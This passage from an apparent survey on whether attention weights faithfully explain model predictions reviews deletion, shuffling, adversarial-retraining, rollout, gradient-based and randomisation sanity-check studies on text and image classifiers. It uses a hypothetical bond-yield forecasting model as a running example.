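Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the missing sign misleads. Their test removes the highest-scoring input from the example. If the score was positive but the model becomes more confident in its original answer, the explanation has the direction of the input's effect wrong, which they call a violation. They ran the test on nine explanation methods and nine datasets, and averaged the results over three ways of removing an input.

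The most attended input worked against the model's answer in 31 percent of Yelp reviews, 28 percent of news items and 40 percent of questions about images. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient cut these rates to 2, 3 and 6 percent. This should help because, in the one-head formula, the gradient of the forecast with respect to $a_j$ would be $\eta_j$ if the weights could vary freely. Attention times gradient would then be $a_j\eta_j$, which is the direct contribution.

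Some of the improvement comes from something other than the sign. When Liu and colleagues kept only the absolute size of the gradient, the rates were still just 15, 7 and 25 percent. Because this score is never negative, it can only have done better by ranking a different input first.

In the remaining 60 to 72 percent of cases, the most attended input supported the answer, or at least did not count against it, so Liu and colleagues do not call attention-based explanations meaningless. In classification, a reader can at least guess that a highlighted word favours the predicted class. With a yield forecast, the reader has no similar basis for guessing whether a highlighted word raised or lowered the prediction.

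Other common tests can miss this failure. In two of the image models, raw attention had violation rates of about 40 percent but still scored well on two standard measures of importance, sometimes better than attention times gradient. Those measures average over many inputs, while the violations were concentrated in the top-ranked one.

### Words that have already mixed

The formula assigns a contribution to each position in the text, and a highlight attributes that contribution to the word at that position. In a language model's later layers, however, the vector at each position also contains information from neighbouring words, so the vector for "elevated" may carry much of the meaning of "inflation".

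Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of the original word remains in each internal vector. They took the gradient of the vector with respect to every input token and calculated each token's share of the total. Across 408 examples, a token's median share of its own vector in BERT was 30.6 percent after one layer, 14.4 percent after six and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30 percent of positions.

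The same experiments give some support to word-level labels. The examples averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7 percent is about six times the 1.7 percent that each token would contribute in an equal split. Brunner and colleagues also recovered 93 percent of the original tokens from the last layer with a linear transformation. Most of the context came from nearby words, so a highlight on "elevated" may be a fair guide to the surrounding phrase or sentence, even if it is a poor guide to the word itself.

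In a text-fusion forecaster, the cross-attention weights often refer to vectors from the text encoder's final layers, where mixing is greatest.

### Attention across layers and heads

One way to trace these mixtures back to words is attention rollout, which comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. For each layer it averages the attention matrices of all heads into $\bar{A}$ and adds the identity matrix $I$ to allow for residual connections:

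$$\tilde{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives an estimate of how much each input token feeds into each final position.

Suppose a forecaster's cross-attention puts a weight of 0.2 on "inflation" and 0.8 on "elevated". In the text encoder's single layer, the position for "elevated" puts 0.8 on "inflation" and 0.2 on itself. Accounting for the residual connection changes these weights to 0.4 and 0.6. If the adjusted weights for the "inflation" position are 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on "elevated", rollout gives "inflation" 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. "Elevated" also gets 0.5, although its cross-attention weight is four times that of "inflation".

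Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. They also tested a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input. To check each method's scores, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the model's prediction. Last-layer attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

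The gain did not carry over to a larger pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and compared the scores with input gradients instead. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients are an imperfect benchmark, but the same comparison on the verb task had given correlations of 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

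Rollout corrects for mixing but still omits the value vectors. Its scores are all non-negative and don't depend on which output is being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, in image classifiers, rollout is the same whichever class scores highest. A forecaster that predicts several series from one text representation would likewise have one rollout map for all of them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to Transformers that predict a single number, uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for the path the model's internal vectors actually take.

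### Attention compared with gradients and LIME

The studies above measure one omission at a time. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, put attention and two post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, into the same algebra. Their model classifies the sentiment of a text with one layer of attention, several heads and a linear output. For a single head, with $W_V$ and $W_K$ as the matrices that produce values and keys, their formula for the gradient is

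$$\nabla_{x_j}\hat{y} = a_j\,W_V^{\top}\lambda + \frac{a_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(\eta_j-\hat{y})\,W_K^{\top}q$$

A small change to token $j$ alters its value vector, which produces the term with $W_V$. It also alters the token's key and therefore its attention weight, which produces the term with $W_K$. Both terms are proportional to $a_j$, so we should expect some correlation between attention and gradients in this model. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this correlation may not hold in deeper models.

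Taking the dot product of the gradient with $x_j$ gives the signed saliency measure that Bastings and Filippova recommend:

$$\nabla_{x_j}\hat{y}\cdot x_j = a_j\eta_j + a_j s_j\,(\eta_j-\hat{y})$$

where $s_j$ is the token's raw attention score. The direct contribution appears again, together with an adjustment for the shift in attention.

LIME, the other post-hoc method, replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's coefficient is its explanation. For long texts whose words are all different, Lopardo and colleagues proved that the coefficient is approximately

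$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\bigl(a_j\eta_j - a_j^{0}\eta_j^{0}\bigr)$$

Here $a_j^{0}$ and $\eta_j^{0}$ are the weight and value effect that the placeholder would have in the same position. The formula closely matched five runs of LIME on a 99-token review.

If the output layer cancels a token's value vector, so that $\eta_j = 0$, the token contributes nothing directly, but a highlight can still show it at full strength. LIME will reflect the zero contribution as long as the placeholder also contributes little. Lopardo and colleagues computed seven scores for the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Only the two that combined the heads' attention weights ranked "popular" first. Every method marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input showed its contribution as negative.

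Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are more informative than attention weights alone, though none is entirely satisfactory. Under the LIME formula, for example, a word that matters has a score near zero if the placeholder happens to contribute the same amount. Sarpong and Commey cite a more general result by Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. An attention weight that disagrees with gradients or LIME is therefore not necessarily wrong.

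### When the weights may still be informative

None of this algebra shows that the weights are uninformative in a particular trained model. Ranking two tokens by weight gives the right order of direct contributions whenever the value effects are similar in size. More precisely, token $i$ has the larger contribution if

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} > \frac{|\eta_j|}{|\eta_i|}$$

In the invented example, "policy" has six times the weight of "inflation", but "inflation" has 20 times the value effect, so the highlight puts the two tokens in the wrong order. The order would have been right if the value effect of "inflation" had been only three times that of "policy".

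Even for a single task, training may or may not produce weights of this kind. Lopardo and colleagues describe work by Cui and colleagues on a Transformer that learns to count how often each token occurs. Training can reach either of two solutions, one where the attention weights barely depend on the tokens and one where they vary strongly with the tokens' content. Both have the same architecture, so a researcher can't tell from its equations which solution a given model has reached.

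### Methods that add gradients or learn from attention

Multiplying attention by its gradient approximately restores the value effect that attention weights leave out. Recent methods build on this idea. *GMAR* (2025) adds gradients to rollout for image models. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) work with text classifiers. They set negative gradients to zero, multiply every attention weight by its gradient, and average the products over all layers and heads. They then use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, to turn the products into token scores.

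Their best-performing version uses only the weights from BERT's classification token, whose final vector determines the prediction. They note that the Shapley step only rescales the scores in this case, so the method amounts to attention times positive gradient. The table compares it with attention alone, random scores and SHAP, which estimates each token's effect by running the model on many partly masked copies of the text. The figures are average drops in the model's output after masking the top-scoring tokens, so a larger drop is better.

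| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDb) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention alone | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Adding gradients increased the drop by 66 to 77 percent, making it close to or larger than SHAP's. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SHAP needs many forward passes. SHAP still did better on a companion test of how well the top tokens alone preserve the prediction. Attention alone did clearly better than random scores on all three datasets, which is direct evidence that the weights carried some information in these classifiers.

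Setting negative gradients to zero makes sense for classification, where the aim is to find support for one class. In the invented yield forecast, it would give "easing" a score of zero, even though that word produced the predicted fall. Highlights for a forecasting model would therefore need to keep the gradient's sign.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to turn attention patterns into token scores. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one in each direction between the token and the classification token for each of 12 heads. Its training targets are words that people, or a language model imitating them, marked as justifying the correct answer. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks and tested it on the remaining one, in all three combinations. Its F1 scores, which measure overlap with human markings on a scale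 from 0 to 1, were 0.398, 0.468 and 0.473. The best of 12 existing methods scored 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396.

ExpNet is fast and its highlights agree better with human judgement, which makes them more plausible but does not show that they are more faithful to the model. Mihaila prefers to judge highlights by their agreement with people, partly because deletion tests rely on unnatural text. But agreement with people can be a weak measure too. On the task of judging grammar, marking words at random scored 0.387, higher than all 12 existing methods.

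## Experiments that change attention in a trained classifier

The algebra shows that attention weights can misrepresent what a model relies on, but not how often they do. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, started the dispute over attention by testing this on trained text classifiers. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should match other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

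Most of Jain and Wallace's results concern a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before Transformers. It reads a text one word at a time, forwards and backwards, and keeps a running memory, so its vector for each word can contain information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. For comparison, they trained an "averaging" model, which has the same attention layer but encodes each word without information from its neighbours.

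The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news by topic, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a passage. Average text length ranged from 8 to 2,188 tokens across datasets.

### Agreement with gradients and deletion

In the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by the effect of deleting them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives average correlations with the attention weights for some of the tasks. Where an entry is a range, it spans the averages for two classes.

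| Task | Recurrent model, gradients | Recurrent model, deletion | Averaging model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
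| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Across all tasks, the correlations with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent model and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging model. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means two rankings put about 69 percent of word pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.08 means they do so for 54 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

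Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion are imperfect measures, but on average the two agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with the recurrent model's attention. Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words equally, so the order of "the" and "of" matters as much as the order of two important words. Jain and Wallace reply that this kind of noise should have lowered the other correlations too. They concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words. Those are the words a highlight displays, so a low τ over a whole text doesn't show whether the highlight is right.

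The averaging model's higher correlations follow partly from the algebra. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, which makes a word's gradient score in this model close to the size of its direct contribution, $|a_j\eta_j|$. The correlation then measures how often the weights alone rank the contributions correctly. In the recurrent model, each vector mixes information from several words. The gradient is traced back to all of them, while the attention map assigns the vector's whole weight to one word. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing explains the weaker agreement.

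This matters for forecasters built on language models, which also mix context heavily, as Brunner and colleagues found in BERT. The results from the recurrent model are therefore a better guide to such forecasters than those from the averaging model, although neither model is a Transformer. Highlights would be more likely to be faithful in a forecaster that used prices to attend to separate word vectors before any mixing.

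### Shuffled weights and a search for alternatives

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling changed this by a median of only 0.006.

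That example is less striking than it looks, because a probability near zero changes little even when the score that the model converts into a probability changes substantially. A rise from 0.010 to 0.016 corresponds to an increase of about 0.48 in that score, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.62. A yield forecast has no such lower limit, so shuffling the attention weights in a forecasting model would be a more sensitive test.

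In every dataset, Jain and Wallace found other texts where one word had a large attention weight but shuffling the weights barely affected the output. In the diabetes data, though, when the model had found evidence of the disease, moving attention away from that evidence changed the prediction substantially, probably because a few words in the notes are strong evidence by themselves.

In the third test, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. They often found alternatives close to the maximum, though positive diabetes cases were again an exception. For the film review, one alternative moved the emphasis from "waste"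 to "was" and still gave a probability of 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but raise two objections to the shuffling and the search. One is that the new weights are detached from the model. The original weights come from a component that was trained together with the model's other parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced that component's output separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the new weights. They had acknowledged that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention module. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to produce alternative weights.

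Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. The model reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Jain and Wallace answer that if several explanations hold at once, a model should highlight all of them.

The exclusivity objection fits the algebra of attention weights because an alternative set of weights that emphasises "was" doesn't show that "waste" contributed nothing under the weights the model used. But the alternative does rule out inferring that the model must have relied on "waste" because the word was highlighted. Removing an input tests the ranking claim more directly than replacing the weights does.

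### Removing the most attended input

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took the removal approach at about the same time. They set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and reran the rest of the model. The deletion scores in the invented yield example use the same arithmetic. Because the encoder has already run, the test removes a vector from the attention layer but leaves the word in the text. It therefore tests a weaker claim about attention than Jain and Wallace did, that the weights rank the attention layer's own inputs correctly.

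Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort questions by topic and to predict the ratings of film, product and business reviews. Their main models combine words into sentence vectors and then apply a final attention layer to those vectors. For each text, they compared removing the sentence with the highest attention weight with removing a random one.

In 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removing the most attended sentence nor removing a random one changed the predicted class. When only one removal changed it, that was usually the removal of the most attended sentence. On the dataset with the fewest changes, only removing the most attended sentence changed the class in 8.7 percent of texts, and only removing the random sentence did so in 1.3 percent. Removing the most attended sentence also nearly always changed the predicted probabilities more. But even when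 its attention weight exceeded the random sentence's by 0.4, the two effects were often almost the same.

Serrano and Smith point out that redundancy could explain many of these null results, since a question may contain several sentences about sport. They still found so many null results surprising, because these models typically attended over ten or fewer sentences.

To allow for redundancy, they removed inputs one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision with few removals. Removing inputs in order of attention usually worked better than removing them at random, and ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often worked better still. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least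 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In a model with one attention head, this gradient corresponds to the value effect $\eta_j$, which a highlight leaves out.

The encoder again made a large difference. In recurrent models that attended directly to words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large fraction of the text before the decision changed, although only a few words had high weights. They had to remove far fewer words when the encoder combined each word only with the two words on either side, and fewer still when there was no encoder. In models without an encoder, removing words in order of attention worked about as well as removing them in order of gradient, or better.

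Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and by no means fail-safe. This conclusion is more measured than Jain and Wallace's title, and it fits the results of both studies better. Attention predicted importance better than chance throughout, but not well enough for a reader to trust a particular highlight without another test.

### Redundancy in language models

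These 2019 results come from older models, mostly with recurrent encoders, that have a single attention layer or two in a hierarchy. Transformers have many layers and heads, so they have more ways to compensate when a researcher removes something.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this compensation in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads contribute heavily to producing the right name. Removing all three only reduced the model's margin in favour of that name from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

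Some of this apparent repair may predate the intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces part of it to heads that counteract the main ones in the intact model. Removing the main heads also changes this counteracting effect, which can look like a backup switching on. Under either explanation, a small effect from removing one component is poor evidence that the component was unimportant. A tester would therefore need to remove the October statement's two passages on inflation together as well as separately.

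### Changing attention in current language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention in Transformer language models by adding a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax. This is a gentler change than shuffling, because the model's queries and keys still help determine every weight. In the cases they checked, the strongest setting raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 percent.

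They then measured whether the models made better use of context. GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90, a net effect of about zero. The three-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 did worse by up to 5 points, though that result comes from only two runs.

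The tokens themselves could still matter. When Dangal and Shakya replaced prepositions in OPT's input, the probability of the target word fell by an average of 0.088. At 16 of 21 distances, it fell more than when they replaced the same number of content words. They infer that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, and that extra attention to them adds little. The main weakness is that they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the null results at longer distances are less certain. They also increased attention only to function words, and in every layer and head at once, so the experiment is weak evidence about a word such as "inflation".

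In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) compared the amount of attention in each layer with its effect. They compressed a passage into one artificial vector and placed it before the passage in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's accuracy at choosing a sensible continuation fell from 61.9 to 40.8 percent. The vector attracted 20 to 60 percent of the attention in some layers, which makes it look like the obvious cause of the drop.

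To locate the damage, Tarasov and colleagues blocked all attention to the vector in chosen layers. Blocking it in any single late layer, where the vector received the most attention, made almost no difference. Blocking it in just the first several layers restored normal accuracy. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy recovered only once they reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B behaved the same way. An artificial vector is an unusual input, but the experiment gives reason for caution about highlights drawn from whichever layer has the most striking attention pattern.

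The discrepancy also occurs with real inputs. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a Transformer whose inputs are numbers indexed by position, many of them at prime positions. The researchers replaced the model's internal vectors at each position and measured the change in its output. Position 31 had the largest effect, yet its attention weight in the head they list was below 0.01. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but not one of the ten most influential. The attention weights did correctly indicate that prime positions mattered, and the other highly attended position, 13, had the second-largest effect. A highlight might similarly pick out the right part of an announcement but the wrong words within it.

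### When blocking attention does change the answer

Attention can still matter to the computation. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), researchers gave language models a passage, a question and a set of answer options, and stopped the options from attending to the passage. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by an average of 16.3 percentage points across four datasets. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, it fell from 73.9 to 49.6 percent. The effect depended on the task and the model. On a test of logical reasoning, the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 rose by 3.1 points from 27.3 percent.

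Information about a word can also reach the output indirectly, through other words. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports an experiment that blocked the surrounding words from attending to a name but left all other attention in place. The model often failed to copy the name correctly, and restoring the blocked attention in only one or two layers could be enough to supply the missing information. The attention weight from the output to the name therefore doesn't fully show how the model uses the name.

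These experiments test whether a pathway matters, but not whether larger weights within it mark the more important words. A forecasting model could depend heavily on cross-attention to an announcement even if its highlights ranked the words poorly by importance.

Interventions can also identify which heads matter. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how the counts affected Pythia-410M's preference between two answers. Removing one to 12 selected heads eliminated 65.5 to 91.6 percent of the effect. They selected these heads using the results of interventions rather than the size of attention weights.

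Such results depend on the intervention doing what the researcher intended. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code that was supposed to switch off one GPT-2 attention head at a time. The code acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs, so it removed a slice of the mixture instead. Results from the faulty and corrected versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

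With the corrected code, Huang selected five heads on one half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. This is good evidence that the five heads mattered, but the evidence that they mattered specifically to the task was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). Huang cautions that removing a head by setting its output to zero creates a state that never occurred in training, which may itself cause some of the drop.

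### Averaging across heads, and learning which ones to trust

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares average, maximum and rollout attention, three ways of combining the attention weights from a language model's heads and layers. Average and maximum attention agreed moderately to strongly, with squared correlations of 0.67 to 0.96, but rollout was almost uncorrelated with either (at most 0.054). Different language models also had very similar attention scores even when deleting words affected the models differently. Two forecasting models could therefore display similar highlights but depend on different words.

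In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use deletion to learn which heads are informative. In one example, a language model answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. One head has high weights on the three field-goal distances in the passage, while two others focus on seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads would mix the informative weights with noise.

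Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores a piece of text $j$ as

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{hj}$$

where $a_{hj}$ is the attention from head $h$ to that piece. To fit the coefficients, they delete random parts of many training texts and measure how the probability of the model's original answer changes. After that, scoring a new text requires only its attention weights. The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that run many deletions for every text, including in cases where simple averaging was quite inaccurate.

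The attention weights in these models contained usable information about which inputs mattered, but extracting it required deletion experiments. A forecasting researcher could fit the same kind of coefficients to changes in a predicted yield, provided that the model uses its attention weights to compute the forecast and that deleting text changes the forecast.

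## Experiments that retrain or randomise the model

The interventions described so far change the internals of a trained model. Researchers can also retrain a model under altered conditions, or replace its learned parameters with random numbers, and then compare predictions and highlights. Wiegreffe and Pinter used retraining to make the strongest case for using attention as an explanation, with qualifications. They took six of Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks and the same kind of model, a recurrent encoder with one attention layer.

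### Equal weights in place of learned ones

Wiegreffe and Pinter began with a version of the model that gives every word the same weight. The table compares its F1 scores with the ordinary model's. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
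| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Assuming the models predict about as many positive cases as there are, equal weights add roughly 44 errors on the 1,614 hospital notes in the diabetes test set, but only about 15 on the 3,800 news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news articles and sports posts from their later experiments because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the SST sentences as a borderline case.

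Where equal attention weights do nearly as well, it is unsurprising that Jain and Wallace could rearrange the weights without much effect. Those tasks are therefore equally poor evidence for and against attention, and a highlight from such a model cannot be taken to explain its accuracy.

But a particular trained model may rely on attention even if the task doesn't require it. When the attention weights are equal from the start of training, the encoder can learn to compensate, for instance by giving irrelevant words vectors that have little effect on the output. To find out whether the original model relies on its attention weights, a researcher would have to make them equal in that model without retraining it.

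### A model trained to attend differently

To find alternative weights that a trained model could produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model, the adversary, to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD, the total variation distance, is the gap between their predicted probabilities in a two-class task. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, increases as the adversary's attention weights $\alpha_a$ move away from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the attention weights to differ.

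On each of the four remaining tasks, they found an adversary with about the same F1 as the original and an average attention divergence above 0.4 (the maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69). The tasks differed when they pushed the adversaries to diverge further. On the IMDb film reviews, the divergence reached 0.615 and F1 was still 0.905. On the diabetes hospital notes, a divergence of 0.646 reduced F1 to 0.690, which is worse than with equal attention weights. Attention could therefore change much less on the hospital notes than on the film reviews without lowering F1.

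For the same change in prediction, Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search found attention weights much further from the original than Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarially trained models did. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the search considerably exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate, but they concede that their own results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a model from its attention weights.

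However, an adversary is a different model, and its encoder may store information in different token vectors. The encoder could copy the relevant information from "waste" into the vector for "was", and the adversary could then attend to "was" even if the original model relied on "waste".

### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the attention weights contain information about the words themselves by transferring them to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. They imposed a set of weights on every text, in training and in testing, and measured F1 again.

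| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the original model's weights were more useful than those the simple network learned, though by only 0.007 on SST. This is good evidence that the original model's weights were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews.

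The exception is anaemia, where the adversary's weights did as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that positive cases in such records tend to contain a few telltale words, which an adversary can hardly avoid. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original's on anaemia than on the other tasks (a divergence of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61).

The diabetes result is unclear because the adversary that supplied those weights had an F1 of only 0.690, so it had failed to match the original model. IMDb is a fairer comparison because that adversary was as accurate as the original, yet its weights produced a score of 0.700 instead of 0.905.

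Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the attention weights encode a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. That makes the weights useful, but a faithful highlight has to describe a particular model. The encoder may also classify a review as negative before the attention layer sets any weights. The model can then put the weight on negative words, which transmits that classification to the simpler network.

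### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce different highlights, because training involves random choices such as the starting parameters. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model with eight seeds to measure how much attention normally varies. Attention was surprisingly stable on the SST sentences. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, it varied so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's very different alternative attention patterns seemed less remarkable.

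If retraining the model with a different random seed changes which words attention highlights in a hospital note, each set of highlights may still be faithful to its own model, but none of them is a finding about hospital notes in general.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied the same problem in Transformers. For each task, they trained 200 copies of a pretrained language model with different seeds and kept a set of equally accurate ones. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a prediction's score back through the layers to give each token a share.

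In one artificial task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the copies' explanations agreed almost perfectly. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. For those sentences, the correlation between one copy's explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7, compared with the roughly zero that random explanations would give. Highlights can't mark missing words, which is a limitation for central bank statements because a bank may signal a change by dropping a phrase it used last time.

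Stability also differed between two realistic tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news reports from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary. Single words rarely signal how a market will react, so an economic forecasting model's highlights may well vary between seeds.

### Random parameters and random labels

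*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that use randomness as a control. It studied image classifiers, whose explanations are maps of the important pixels. Some popular maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any trained model, so looking sensible is weak evidence that a map depends on the classifier.

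The parameter test computes an explanation for a trained network, replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, and computes the explanation again. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively from the output downwards and also one at a time. If the explanation stays the same throughout, it can't depend on what the network learned.

The label test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised them. Its accuracy was above 95 percent on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels can't reflect the true relationship between images and labels. For example, an explanation that stayed the same after training on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses would tell us nothing about how the scans relate to disease.

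Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the parameters. When they trained the model on random labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still covered plausible parts of the image.

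Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. Their maps of a photographed bird still had a recognisable outline of the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the originals. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

Text can behave differently from images. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran both tests on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. After they randomised its parameters, the median similarity between the old and new integrated-gradients scores was close to zero. They suggest that the input's influence largely cancels out when the method adds up the many entries of a token's vector. This result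 is reassuring about integrated gradients on text, but it comes from a small set of examples and doesn't cover attention weights.

Part of the result for attention weights follows from the equations. Within one pass through the network, a layer's attention weights depend on its own queries and keys and on earlier layers. So randomising only the later layers leaves those attention weights unchanged, even if the predictions become worthless.

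### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The map for a trained network should highlight it, and the map for a random network may too, so similar maps don't necessarily mean that the method ignores the model.

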